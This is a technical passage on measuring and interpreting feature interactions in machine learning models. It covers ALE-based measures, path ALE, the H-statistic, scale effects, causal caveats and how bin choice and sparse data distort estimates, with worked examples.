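Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, measure all the interactions in a model together. They add the average prediction and all the ALE main effects to form a first-order model, $f_{\mathrm{ALE},1}$, and measure how badly it reproduces $f$. With squared error, their interaction strength is

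$$\mathrm{IAS}=\frac{\sum_i\big[f(x_i)-f_{\mathrm{ALE},1}(x_i)\big]^2}{\sum_i\big[f(x_i)-\bar f\,\big]^2}$$

where $\bar f$ is the average prediction. This equals one minus the $R^2$ of the first-order model when the targets are the predictions of $f$ instead of the observed responses. If there are only two features, the error is the pure interaction term, so IAS equals the ALE share and is 6.1% on the grid. With more features it combines the interactions of every pair and every larger group, which Molnar and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

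IAS was computed for seven types of model on four data sets. Linear models and boosted additive models scored zero, as they should. Random forests scored 0.06 on daily bicycle rentals, 0.25 on superconductors and 0.30 on abalone. On abalone, a support vector machine had the same prediction error as the forest but scored only 0.12. Two equally accurate models of the same data can differ widely in how much they rely on interactions, so IAS describes the model rather than the data.

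Molnar and colleagues also use IAS to choose between models, because main effect plots describe a model more faithfully when its interactions are weak. They searched for models to predict tasters' ratings, from 0 to 10, of 4,870 white wines. The most accurate model had a mean absolute error of 0.41 and an interaction strength of 0.64. Among models with a strength of at most 0.2, the lowest error was noticeably higher, at 0.52.

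### One product, several answers

On the grid, the ALE share and $H^2$ are both small. They can also disagree completely, as the product $f=x_1x_2$ of two standard normal features with correlation $\rho$ shows. To find the variance of its pure interaction term, we replace the features with their scaled sum and difference:

$$S=\frac{X_1+X_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad D=\frac{X_1-X_2}{\sqrt2}$$

These are independent normal variables with variances $1+\rho$ and $1-\rho$. The product is $(S^2-D^2)/2$, and $X_1^2+X_2^2=S^2+D^2$, so the pure interaction term becomes

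$$X_1X_2-\frac{\rho}{2}(X_1^2+X_2^2)=\frac{1-\rho}{2}S^2-\frac{1+\rho}{2}D^2$$

The square of a normal variable with mean zero and variance $v$ has a variance of $2v^2$. Therefore

$$V_{12}=\frac{(1-\rho)^2}{4}\,2(1+\rho)^2+\frac{(1+\rho)^2}{4}\,2(1-\rho)^2=(1-\rho^2)^2$$

and the prediction variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X_1X_2)=\frac14\big[2(1+\rho)^2+2(1-\rho)^2\big]=1+\rho^2$$

Both partial dependence main effects are zero, so the numerator of $H^2$ equals the denominator.

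| Correlation | Interaction variance | Prediction variance | ALE share | $H^2$ | Missed by the best additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 1.25 | 45% | 1 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 0.036 | 1.81 | 2% | 1 | 1% |

At a correlation of 0.9, the ALE share is only 2% because the average prediction and the two ALE main effects together reproduce the model closely on data like these. The correlation does not weaken the interaction in the formula, where raising $x_1$ by one unit still changes the prediction by $x_2$. The ALE share helps in deciding whether main effect plots adequately describe the model on its own data.

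An $H^2$ of 1 means that changing either feature alone leaves the population's average prediction unchanged, so the joint effect comes entirely from the interaction. $H^2$ is more useful to someone who plans to set the features independently, for example in an experiment. However, if the model is fitted to strongly correlated features, $H^2$ may mostly reflect how the model extrapolates.

The last column is the variance of Hooker's interaction term divided by the prediction variance, which for this product is $(1-\rho^2)^2/(1+\rho^2)^2$. Unlike the other two measures, it cannot exceed 100%, and it is the best of the three for deciding whether an additive model could replace $f$. *midr* (2025) describes a direct approach to this question, maximum interpretation decomposition, which chooses the effects up to a given order to minimise the "uninterpreted variation ratio". An optimal solution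 always exists but may not be unique.

### Interactions among three or more features

IAS cannot tell us whether the part of the model that main effects miss comes from pairs or from larger groups. Zhu and Apley suggest adding every pure pair term to the first-order model and computing a second-order $R^2$:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{ALE},2}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big[f(X)-f_{\mathrm{ALE},2}(X)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}\big[f(X)\big]}$$

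Here $f_{\mathrm{ALE},2}$ is the sum of the average prediction, all the main effects and all the pair terms. By the decomposition theorem, $f$ differs from this sum only by interactions among three or more features. If $R^2_{\mathrm{ALE},2}$ is close to 1, the main effects and pair terms describe the model well on the data. If it is much lower, the pair plots leave out important higher-order interactions, even if each plot is accurate.

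For the product $x_1x_2x_3$ of independent standard normal features, the second-order $R^2$ is 0, which alerts the analyst to the interaction that the flat plots of features and pairs fail to show. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ have correlation $\rho$ and $x_3$ is independent of both, it becomes

$$R^2_{\mathrm{ALE},2}=1-\frac{(1-\rho^2)^2}{1+2\rho^2}$$

This value is 0.63 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.99 at 0.9, although the formula is still a product of all three features. Like the ALE share, the second-order $R^2$ depends on how much of an interaction is visible in the data.

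### Total effects and path ALE

An analyst may also want to know how much a single feature interacts with all the others together. One way to measure this is to compare the variance of the feature's main effect with the variance of its total effect, which includes its interactions. The simplest total effect is the sum of the main effect and all the pair terms that involve the feature. Zhu and Apley define this measure, but it leaves out higher-order interactions, and its variance can be smaller than that of the main effect alone. On the grid, the main effect of $x_1$ has a variance of 0.81, but adding the interaction reduces it to 0.49 because the two are negatively correlated. The coarse grid alone does not explain the drop, since the variance also falls from 0.72 to 0.50 for $f=x_1x_2-x_1^2$ with standard normal features and a correlation of 0.8.

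Path ALE avoids both problems. Zhu and Apley start with the local effects that they would use for an ordinary main effect, but do not average them within each bin:

1. Cut the range of $x_1$ into $K$ bins and compute the local effect for each observation.
2. Link one local effect from each bin to form a path, and repeat until there are $n/K$ paths that use every observation once.
3. Add up the local effects along each path, which gives $n/K$ curves instead of one. Shift every curve to be zero at the same value of $x_1$, chosen to make the variance in the next step as small as possible.
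4. Take the variance over all the curves and all the observed values of $x_1$. This is the total effect.

If $x_1$ has no interactions, all the local effects in a bin are equal, so the curves coincide and the total effect equals the main effect. If it has interactions, the curves differ. Their average is still the ordinary ALE curve, apart from a constant, so the variance splits into two parts:

$$\text{total effect}=\text{main effect variance}+\text{average variance between curves at the same }x_1$$

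The last term cannot be negative. Zhu and Apley prove that the total effect is therefore never smaller than the main effect, and that the two are equal only if the model is additive in $x_1$.

They illustrate the method with $f=x_1+x_2+2(x_1-0.5)(x_2-0.5)$, where the features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The local slope in $x_1$ is $2x_2$. Following observations with the same $x_2$ gives straight lines with slopes between 0 and 2, which cross at $x_1=0.5$. The total effect is 1/9, and the main effect variance is 1/12. The difference, 1/36, is the variance of the pure interaction term.

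With correlated features, the gap can differ from the interaction variance. For the product of two standard normal features with correlation $\rho$, linking local effects of the same rank gives a gap of $1-\rho^2$, while the interaction variance is $(1-\rho^2)^2$. At $\rho = 0.9$, these are 0.19 and 0.036. The gap is larger because it measures how much the effect of $x_1$ varies among observations with the same $x_1$, including variation that main effects could partly reproduce.

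### How to link the paths

The simplest way to form paths is to sort the local effects in each bin and link the smallest across bins, then the second smallest, and so on. These quantile paths work well for smooth models, but they exaggerate interactions when the model's predictions are noisy. Even if the noise in one bin is unrelated to the noise in the next, sorting puts unusually low local effects in one path and unusually high ones in another, so the curves spread apart.

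Connected paths reduce this problem by linking observations with similar values of the other features, so that random errors tend to cancel along a path. With two features, the algorithm sorts the observations by $x_2$. With more, it splits the observations in every bin in half at the median of another feature. It chooses the feature for which the average local effects of the two halves differ most, since that feature probably interacts with $x_1$. It then splits each half in the same way until every group has one observation from each bin, and each group forms a path. Zhu and Apley admit that the gap is an imperfect measure of interaction strength, because someone could construct paths for which the gap does not grow with the interaction.

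### Experiments with path ALE

Zhu and Apley first reused the design of the earlier neural network experiment on $x_1+x_2^2$, with 100 samples. This function has no interaction, so the total and main effects should be equal. As square roots, the average total and main effects were 0.289 and 0.288 for $x_1$, and 0.308 and 0.307 for $x_2$.

They also computed two popular measures of feature importance that rely on extrapolation. Permutation importance is the increase in prediction error after shuffling a feature's values. Shapley values divide each prediction among the features according to how much each one contributes when added to different groups of the others. Relative to their averages, both measures varied two to four times as much between samples as the ALE measures. In one sample, the Shapley importances were 0.689 for $x_1$ and 0.005 for $x_2$, although the two features are about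 equally important. The most uneven pair of ALE total effects was 0.202 and 0.379.

The second simulation had an interaction. Zhu and Apley generated 10,000 observations of four features, each uniform between 0 and 1. The correlation was 0.9 between $x_2$ and $x_3$ and 0.2 between $x_1$ and $x_3$. The response was the sum of a main effect for each of the first three features, the interaction $13.86(x_1-0.5)(x_2-0.5)$ and some noise. The three main effects and the interaction each had a variance of 4/3. The fourth feature had no effect. The table gives square roots for $x_1$, which interacts with $x_2$, and for $x_3$, which has no interactions. We calculated the first row from the formula.

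| | $x_1$ main | $x_1$ total, connected | $x_1$ total, quantile | $x_3$ main | $x_3$ total, connected | $x_3$ total, quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 1.155 | 1.633 | 1.633 | 1.155 | 1.155 | 1.155 |
| Neural network | 1.156 | 1.633 | 1.627 | 1.139 | 1.140 | 1.140 |
| Boosted trees | 1.176 | 1.652 | 1.786 | 1.155 | 1.169 | 1.322 |
| Random forest | 1.208 | 1.685 | 2.171 | 1.218 | 1.237 | 1.773 |

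We have to square the entries before subtracting to find the gap. For $x_1$ in the neural network, the gap is 1.33, almost exactly the variance of the true interaction. For $x_3$ in the random forest, the connected paths give a gap of 0.05, but the quantile paths give 1.66, which would suggest a stronger interaction than the real one. Connected paths are therefore safer for tree-based models.

All three models predicted about equally well in cross-validation. The main effects of $x_2$ and $x_3$ are equally strong, but $x_2$ also has an interaction. Shapley values still ranked $x_3$ above $x_2$ for both tree-based models, and permutation importance did the same for the random forest. The ALE total effects ranked $x_2$ higher in all three models.

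These results support path ALE, but they come from favourable cases. The first simulation has no interaction, and in the second the two interacting features are independent, so neither tests an interaction between correlated features, where the measures of strength disagree most. Zhu and Apley also report only one typical sample from the second simulation.

They then fitted a neural network to the logarithm of hourly bicycle rentals, using 17,333 hours of data and ten features. The hour of the day was the most important feature, with a main effect of 1.233 and a connected total effect of 1.983, again as square roots. The working-day indicator had a main effect of only 0.090 but the second-largest total effect, 0.561. When these values are squared to give variances, its main effect is less than 3% of its total effect, so an analyst who looked only at main effects would probably have dismissed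 the feature.

Computing the connected total effect took about three seconds per feature on a laptop. In this and the previous experiment, permutation importance took 10 seconds to a minute per feature, and Shapley values took 12 to 40 minutes. Path ALE does not identify which features interact, so Zhu and Apley compared the variance of the pure interaction term between the working-day feature and each candidate feature. The interaction with the hour of the day was the strongest.

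## Reading the joint plot and the interaction plot

A measure of interaction strength can show that the effect of a working day on bicycle rentals depends on the hour, but not which hours differ or in which direction. An analyst has to look at a surface plot to see those details. The interaction plot shows the pure interaction term, and the joint plot shows the joint effect.

| | Joint plot | Interaction plot |
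|---|---|---|
| Height at a point | The average prediction plus everything the two features contribute at that combination | How far the joint plot lies above or below the average prediction plus the two main effects |
| Sign | Little meaning in itself; compare the height with the average prediction | Positive if the main effects alone give too low a value, negative if they give too high a value |
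| Contour | Combinations with the same joint effect | Combinations with the same departure from additivity; on the zero contour, the main effects suffice |
| Flat region | Small changes in either feature make no difference on average | Each feature has the same effect as on its main effect curve |

A flat region of the interaction plot isn't necessarily at zero. For the tree that predicts 1 only when both features are high, the interaction plot has four flat regions, each at either 0.25 or −0.25. The prediction is constant within each region, but the main effects still add up to the wrong value.

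Slopes add in the same way as heights. Along $x_1$ at a fixed $x_2$, the slope of the joint plot is the slope of the main effect curve plus the slope of the interaction plot. An upward slope on the interaction plot therefore means that the effect of $x_1$ is more positive at this $x_2$ than its main effect, though the prediction itself may still be falling.

Contours on the joint plot are a poor guide to interactions. The function $x_1^2+x_2^2$ has circular contours and no interaction, while $(x_1+x_2)^2$ has straight, parallel contours and a mixed derivative of 2 everywhere. Comparing the corners of a rectangle is safer. The change along the top edge minus the change along the bottom edge is the same on both plots, because the average and the main effects cancel. This second difference is also more robust than the value of a single cell. On the small grid worked by hand, the published formula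 and the ALEPlot package gave opposite signs for one cell but the same second difference.

Drawing the observations on top of the joint plot also helps. Bodensteiner does this in *Comparison of ALE and PDP* for the function $x_1+x_2-x_3$, where $x_3$ equals $x_2$ plus some noise. The interaction plot for $x_2$ and $x_3$ is almost zero everywhere, as it should be for an additive function. The joint plot rises steeply with $x_2$ and falls steeply with $x_3$, so its contours run parallel to the line $x_3=x_2$. The observations are scattered along that line, so the two features together barely change the prediction for any of them, even though each has a strong main effect.

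### Bicycle rentals by hour and weather

Apley and Zhu show both plots for their neural network that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, using the hour of the day (0 to 23) and the weather situation (1 to 4, where 4 is the worst) as the pair of features. As expected, the main effects show rentals peaking at rush hour and declining as the weather worsens. The interaction ranges from about −50 to +60 rentals per hour.

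On the joint plot, rentals fall as the weather gets worse at every hour, including midnight. The interaction term rises at midnight because it corrects the weather's main effect, which is a large drop averaged over busy and quiet hours. Few bikes are rented at midnight, so the actual drop is smaller than the main effect implies. Someone who mistook the interaction plot for a plot of predictions would wrongly conclude that bad weather increases rentals at midnight.

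A made-up example with two hours and two kinds of weather reproduces the pattern. Suppose that in good weather there are 40 rentals at midnight and 400 at rush hour, that bad weather cuts rentals by 40% at both hours, and that all four combinations of hour and weather are equally common.

| | Joint, good weather | Joint, bad weather | Change | Interaction, good weather | Interaction, bad weather | Change |
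|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | 40 | 24 | −16 | −36 | 36 | +72 |
| Rush hour | 400 | 240 | −160 | 36 | −36 | −72 |

The main effect of bad weather is the average of the two drops, −88. At midnight, −88 + 72 gives the true change of −16, and at rush hour, −88 − 72 gives −160.

The same thing happens whenever one feature scales the effect of another. If the prediction is a product $a(\text{hour})\,b(\text{weather})$ and the two features are independent, the pure interaction term is

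$$\big[a(\text{hour})-\bar a\big]\big[b(\text{weather})-\bar b\big]$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are averages. At quiet hours the first bracket is negative. As the weather worsens, the second bracket falls, so the product of the two rises.

This is why Apley and Zhu suggest that a multiplicative model might suit these data. In the made-up example, the logarithm of rentals drops by 0.51 at both hours, so the interaction disappears. Zhu and Apley later modeled the logarithm of rentals in their work on feature importance. Readers can also check the idea without fitting a new model by taking the logarithm of the existing network's predictions, provided that they are all positive, and recomputing the interaction plot. If the surface becomes nearly flat, the effects of hour and weather are mostly multiplicative. A multiplicative model would miss any interaction that remains.

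### Bright colours and long journeys

In *Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning*, Liu and Yu (2026) introduce ALE plots to social scientists and say that brighter cells in the interaction plot mean stronger interactions. On a palette that runs from dark to bright, this is true only of positive values. The darkest cells hold the most negative values, which can be just as strong, and cells with no interaction are coloured somewhere in between. On the bicycle plot, a reader who followed the advice would notice the +60 and overlook the −50. A palette with a neutral colour at zero and a different hue on either side avoids the problem.

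In their worked example, Liu and Yu correctly read a cell value above 0.1 as meaning that the combined effect of the two features exceeds the sum of their main effects by more than 0.1. Their reading of the curve for a single feature is riskier. They take a height of −0.012 at a feature value of 0.26 to mean a prediction 0.012 below the average, which Bodensteiner explicitly warns against. In Bodensteiner's example, the main effect of $x_2$ is 0.5 at $x_2=2.5$, but observations with that value also have a higher $x_3$, and their average prediction is no higher than that of other observations. The joint plot has the same limitation when other features are correlated with the pair, because it leaves out what those features contribute.

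Each plot's colours are also scaled to its own range. The SLDS-LMU lecture slides show two plots of temperature and humidity side by side for a model of bicycle rentals. The colour scale runs from 3,000 to 5,000 rentals for the partial dependence surface and from −100 to 300 for the ALE interaction. Both plots use the full palette, so a fairly small correction looks as large as the whole joint effect.

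An example in the 2016 version of Apley and Zhu's paper shows the limits of reading a single feature's effect from the interaction plot. They fitted boosted trees to census data on 30,162 people to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and plotted the log-odds. Between 35 and 80 working hours per week, the interaction of age and hours rises by 0.3 for 25-year-olds and falls by 0.5 for 75-year-olds. Adding the main effect of hours turns that fall into a rise of about 0.6, so, as with the bicycles, the fall doesn't mean that longer hours go with lower earnings. The main effect must therefore rise by about 1.1, which makes the total rise for 25-year-olds about 1.4.

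The surface, like the curve for a single feature, joins up small steps measured on different people, so it does not necessarily show how the prediction would change for one 75-year-old whose hours went from 35 to 80. People who work 40 hours at that age may differ from those who work 70 in occupation, education and much else. Black rectangles mark the combinations of age and hours that have no observations. The next section covers such unreliable regions.

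Even where data are plentiful, the accumulated surface may not match the shape of the prediction surface for any individual observation. This can happen with the function $x_1x_2x_3$ when $x_3$ tends to increase with $x_1$. Comparisons between neighbouring cells are the most reliable because they involve similar observations.

### The same model on another scale

The choice between log-odds and probabilities matters for a classifier just as taking logarithms does for bicycle rentals. Suppose a model is additive in log-odds. The log-odds are −4 if neither of two conditions holds, −2 if either one holds, and 0 if both do. Each condition adds 2 regardless of the other, so the second difference is zero. The corresponding probabilities are 0.018, 0.119 and 0.5, and their second difference is

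$$0.5-0.119-0.119+0.018=0.28$$

An analyst who plotted probabilities would find a large interaction in a model that has none in log-odds. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives formulas for interaction on three scales, and they give three different answers for this model. In the formulas, $p_{11}$ is the probability with both treatments, $p_{10}$ and $p_{01}$ are the probabilities with only one, and $p_{00}$ is the probability with neither.

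| Scale | Measure | No interaction | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | $p_{11}-p_{10}-p_{01}+p_{00}$ | 0 | 0.28 |
| Risk ratio | $p_{11}p_{00}/(p_{10}p_{01})$ | 1 | 0.63 |
| Odds ratio | The same formula with odds $p/(1-p)$ in place of $p$ | 1 | 1 |

The interaction is positive for probabilities, negative for risk ratios and absent for odds ratios. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, also warns that even the direction of an interaction can depend on the scale.

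The sign can also change within one scale. If the log-odds are $\alpha+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$ and $p$ is the probability, then

$$\frac{\partial^2p}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}=\beta_1\beta_2\,p(1-p)(1-2p)$$

*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes that interaction on the probability scale can be nonzero even if the model's interaction coefficient is zero. This happens because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so effects shrink near both ends. When both coefficients are positive, the interaction is positive below a probability of 0.5 and negative above it. If the log-odds in the example were 0, 2 and 4, the second difference would be −0.28.

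Some interaction is in fact unavoidable. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, if two variables both cause an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. The algebra is short. If the first two measures in the table both indicated no interaction, then

$$(p_{10}-p_{00})(p_{01}-p_{00})=0$$

and at least one of the variables would have no effect on its own. Finding an interaction on one chosen scale is therefore weak evidence of anything special about the pair.

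The right scale depends on the question. *Annual Research Review* recommends differences in probability for public health, where the number of additional cases matters, and a multiplicative scale for studying a mechanism with successive stages. The analyst should describe the results on the chosen scale. Apley and Zhu plot log-odds in the census example but write that the probability of high earnings increases more for 25-year-olds than for 75-year-olds, which doesn't follow from the log-odds. If a 25-year-old started at log-odds of −4 and a 75-year-old at −1, an increase of 1.4 would raise the 25-year-old's probability by 5 percentage points, while an increase of only 0.6 would raise the 75-year-old's by 13 points.

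Some interactions remain after a change of scale. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* gives the example of a gene that increases a trait in one environment and decreases it in another. No transformation that preserves the order of the values can remove this reversal, because an increase stays an increase. Readers can look for such a reversal on the joint plot, but not on the interaction plot, which changes sign for almost every interaction. If the model has only two features, a reversal on the joint plot shows that no such transformation can remove the interaction. With more features, the plot shows averages, so it is worth recomputing it on the other scale. The bicycle plot has no reversal in the effect of weather, which fits the idea that a logarithm might remove most of the interaction.

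### Effects on the prediction and effects in the world

In all these plots, "effect" means an effect on the prediction. Suppose rentals depend on air temperature alone, but the data contain only the month and the hour. Afternoons are warmer than nights, and in many places the difference is larger in summer, so a good model will learn an interaction between month and hour, and ALE will show it correctly. Yet at a given temperature, neither the month nor the hour makes any difference to rentals. The interaction is real in the model and useful for prediction, but it would mislead a planner who wanted to know what to change. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) lists the use of non-causal features among the common sources of misinterpretation.

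Liu and Yu are more optimistic. They suggest that interpretable machine learning could become a new paradigm for causal inference in public administration, partly because its models are tested on new data, which many regression studies never do. They also want researchers to choose features on theoretical grounds, and they describe following up the results with established causal methods. These safeguards matter more than the accuracy test. The month-and-hour model would predict well on new data from the same city, but we couldn't tell from its accuracy that temperature was responsible.

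The census example has a similar difficulty. Apley and Zhu speculate that 75-year-olds who work very long hours may be more likely to need the money. If so, the interaction reflects which people work 80 hours at that age, not how longer hours would affect anyone else's earnings. Apley and Zhu are careful to write that longer hours are "associated with" higher earnings. To claim that longer hours raise earnings, a researcher would need an experiment or a convincing argument that people with different working hours are otherwise comparable.

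## Distortions from sparse data, bin choice and sampling noise

An ALE surface is an estimate, so a small sample or a poor choice of bins can distort it even if the aim is only to describe the model. Estimation can move or exaggerate an interaction, but it cannot create one in a model that has none. If two features do not interact in $f$, all their second differences are zero, so the estimated surface is zero too (apart from rounding errors) for any data and any number of bins.

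Most flexible models contain some interactions, because they usually pick up weak ones from noise. A model may also be additive wherever there are observations but have an interaction in a corner of the feature space without data. Second-order ALE will detect that interaction if a cell extends into the corner.

### Empty cells

ALE has to extrapolate in the plotted pair of features when some cells of the grid are empty. The accumulated value at a point includes every cell below and to the left of it, so the software must assign a value to the empty ones. ALE does not extrapolate in the other features, because each observation keeps its own values of them.

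Apley and Zhu fill an empty cell with a weighted average from the nearest non-empty cells, using the number of observations in each cell as its weight. Their ALEPlot package takes the ten nearest cells, or fewer if fewer are enough to cover 10% of the data. If it takes three cells with 12, 6 and 2 observations and average second differences of 1, 2 and 4, the fill value is

$$\frac{12\times1+6\times2+2\times4}{20}=1.6$$

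In an additive model the neighbours are all zero, so the fill value is zero as well.

Any rule for filling empty cells is somewhat arbitrary, but often the choice doesn't matter. Apley and Zhu's Theorem 5 states that if an empty cell lies outside the convex hull of the observations (the smallest convex shape that contains them all), changing its fill value does not affect the surface inside the hull.

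They sketch the proof for two negatively correlated features, whose observations run from the upper left of the plane to the lower right. They add $\delta$ to the fill value of an empty cell that lies below and to the left of the data and has its lower left corner at $(a,b)$.

1. The accumulated surface rises by $\delta$ wherever $x_1>a$ and $x_2>b$, because only those sums include the cell.
2. All the observations in the cell's column lie above it, so the surface now rises by an extra $\delta$ for each of them as $x_1$ crosses $a$. The main effect of $x_1$ therefore gains a step of $\delta$ at $a$. In the same way, the main effect of $x_2$ gains a step of $\delta$ at $b$.
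3. Subtracting the main effects leaves a change of $-\delta$ in every quadrant around $(a,b)$ except the lower left.
4. Those three quadrants contain all the data, so the mean also changes by $-\delta$. Subtracting the mean removes the change there and leaves $\delta$ in the lower left quadrant, where there are no observations.

| Quadrant around $(a,b)$ | Change in accumulated surface | Change in the two main effects together | After subtraction | After centring |
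|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper right | $\delta$ | $2\delta$ | $-\delta$ | 0 |
| Upper left | 0 | $\delta$ | $-\delta$ | 0 |
| Lower right | 0 | $\delta$ | $-\delta$ | 0 |
| Lower left | 0 | 0 | 0 | $\delta$ |

The colours in the empty corners of a plot can be arbitrary even when the rest of the surface is not. The values used to fill empty cells do not affect the interaction variance, which weights each cell by its number of observations, but the range of the surface depends on them unless the analyst leaves out the empty cells.

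### Curved data and the consistency theorem

The proof relies on all the observations in the cell's column lying on one side of it, and likewise for its row. A U-shaped band of data breaks this condition. Outdoor temperature and electricity demand can produce such a band, because demand is high on both cold and hot days. An empty cell between the two arms lies inside the convex hull, and its row has observations on both sides. As $x_2$ crosses $b$, the extra $\delta$ is added only for observations on the right arm. If the arms hold equal numbers of observations, the main effect of $x_2$ gains a step of $\delta/2$. After subtraction, the fill value has changed the surface where there are data, lowering it by $\delta/2$ on the part of the left arm above $b$ and raising it by $\delta/2$ on the same part of the right arm.

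This happens only if the band turns back on itself. If it bends but keeps rising, some empty cells lie inside the hull, but the observations in each empty cell's row are still all on one side of it, as are those in its column, so the cancellation works as before.

A larger sample doesn't necessarily fill the gaps. Apley and Zhu's consistency proof assumes that the joint density of the two features is positive throughout the rectangle formed by their ranges, so that every cell eventually receives observations. But in their toy example, where points scatter around the line $x_2=x_1$, the point (0.2, 0.9) is almost ten standard deviations of the noise away from the line, so the cells around it would stay empty in any realistic sample. If the density there is exactly zero, the proof does not apply.

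### Choosing the number of bins

Wide bins bring back the extrapolation that ALE was meant to avoid. With a single bin per feature, second-order ALE evaluates the model at the four corners of the rectangle spanned by the two features' ranges for every observation, even if no data lie near them. Narrow bins keep the evaluations close to the data but leave few observations in each bin to average.

Chang and Chang (2025) measured both problems for single-feature effects in *Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models*. Their function equals $x_1x_2+x_1x_3$ where $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by less than 1.2, and changes steeply beyond that. They drew 1,000 observations, about 95% of them inside this band, and gave $x_3$ a standard deviation of 20. They evaluated the function directly instead of fitting a model to it. The table gives the root mean squared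 error, averaged over the three features and 100 repetitions. The second row is for DALE, a variant of ALE that uses derivatives at the observations and so never evaluates the function away from them.

| Number of bins | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE | 79.97 | 37.96 | 10.03 | 4.64 | 4.92 | 5.00 |
| DALE | 3.15 | 1.81 | 1.62 | 3.09 | 4.76 | 5.01 |

The gap between the rows comes mostly from evaluating the function at distant bin edges, and it disappears by 40 bins. The rise in the second row comes mainly from sampling noise. The slope in $x_1$ contains $x_3$, and with 25 observations in a bin, the average of $x_3$ typically differs from its true value of zero by 4. The function is deliberately extreme, so the best number of bins here doesn't indicate the best number for other data.

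Wide bins also remove detail from the surface, because ALE evaluates the model only at the corners of cells. An interaction that rises and falls again within one cell disappears. If an analyst divides the 24 hours of the day into ten bins, ALE evaluates the model at no more than 11 of those hours and may miss the peak of a rush hour.

For a pair of features, the number of observations per cell falls with the square of $K$:

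| Bins per feature | Cells | Average per cell, 17,393 observations | Average per cell, 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 174 | 10 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 10.9 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1.7 | 0.1 |

The larger sample is the same size as the bicycle data, for which Apley and Zhu requested 100 bins per feature. With two continuous features, that many bins would leave about 18% of the cells empty, even if the features were independent, and another 31% with a single observation. The published plot of hour and weather avoids this problem only because these features have few distinct values, so the cells hold 252 observations on average.

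Having few observations is not always a problem. According to the online chapter *ALE Intervals, Piece-Wise Constant Models and Categorical Features*, the trade-off between narrow bins and large samples exists only if other features influence the local effect. Otherwise, every observation in the bin gives the same difference. For a pair of features, the second differences within a cell vary only if the pair also interacts with a third feature, so without such an interaction, one observation per cell is enough.

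Some software chooses the bins for single features based on the data. The Python package Alibi requires at least four observations per bin by default. *RHALE* (2023) describes a method that uses narrow bins where the effect changes and merges bins where it is constant. In a simulation with a piecewise linear function, the method estimated the average effect and its variation between observations more accurately than bins of any fixed width did.

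### How the error in one cell spreads

Because ALE sums estimates across cells, an error in one cell can affect the whole surface. Suppose a tree predicts $x_3$ if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both above their medians, and 0 otherwise. The three features are independent, and $x_3$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The interaction of $x_1$ and $x_2$ averages to zero over $x_3$, so the true ALE surface is flat.

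In the estimate, only the cell just past both medians has nonzero second differences, and each equals the observation's value of $x_3$. With 17,393 observations and 100 bins per feature, this cell holds about two observations. If their values of $x_3$ are 1.2 and 0.4, the cell average is 0.8. Accumulation adds 0.8 at every point above and to the right, and double centring turns this into 0.2 in two quadrants and −0.2 in the other two. Two observations therefore produce an apparent interaction with a variance of 0.04, which is 16% of the prediction variance of 0.25.

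With ten bins per feature, the same cell would hold about 174 observations, and their average would typically be 0.076 away from zero. The interaction variance would be only about 0.14% of the prediction variance. In both cases the noise increases the estimated interaction strength, because errors of either sign add to the variance when squared.

Narrow bins do less harm if the model is smooth. Take $f=x_1x_2x_3$, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ uniform between 0 and 1 and $x_3$ as before. Each second difference is $x_3/K^2$, and each cell has about $n/K^2$ observations. The variance of the accumulated surface at the far corner is the number of cells times the variance of each cell average:

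$$K^2\times\frac{1}{K^4}\times\frac{K^2}{n}=\frac1n$$

The number of bins cancels out of the variance for the neural network, but for the tree the variance is $K^2/n$, because the jump stays the same size as the cell shrinks. A grid that works for a neural network may therefore be too fine for a tree-based model of the same data.

Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, prove a related result for single features. If the distribution of the data changes while the model stays the same, the uncentred ALE curve at $x_1$ can change by at most

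$$2L\,(x_1-x_{\min})\,d$$

where $L$ is a limit on how steep the model can be, and $d$ measures how much the distribution of the other features changes at the value of $x_1$ where it changes most, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound grows with the distance from the lower end of the range because the curve accumulates every change along the way. Their bound for partial dependence has no such term. Applying the same argument to the mixed derivative gives a bound for pairs that grows with the area of the rectangle between the lower corner and the point. These are worst cases, and they exclude trees, which have jumps and so no finite $L$.

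Second differences of the finished surface avoid this spread. Across a block of cells, the second difference equals the sum of the cell averages inside the block, so errors and fill values outside the block cancel. To check whether bad weather affects the model's predictions more at rush hour than at midnight, a reader only needs to know how many observations lie in the cells between those hours.

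### Measured errors

Studies of ALE's estimation error have so far concentrated on single features. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) compares an estimated ALE curve with that of the true function behind the data, and divides the error into model bias, model variance, estimation bias and estimation variance. If we treat $f$ as fixed, only the estimation bias and variance remain. The bias comes from wide or empty bins. The variance is zero if the feature has no interactions in $f$, and otherwise grows with the expected reciprocal of the number of observations per bin, which is roughly $K/n$ for $K$ bins and $n$ observations.

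One experiment used 1,250 simulated observations with seven independent features. Boosted trees were fitted with either well-tuned settings or settings chosen to overfit. Each curve was estimated at 100 points, either from all the training data or from a validation set of 250 observations after training on the other 1,000. The table gives the estimation variance for a feature that is part of an interaction in the true function.

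| Model | Method | Training data | Validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Partial dependence | 0.0008 | 0.0039 |
| Tuned | ALE | 0.011 | 0.074 |
| Overfitted | Partial dependence | 0.0029 | 0.015 |
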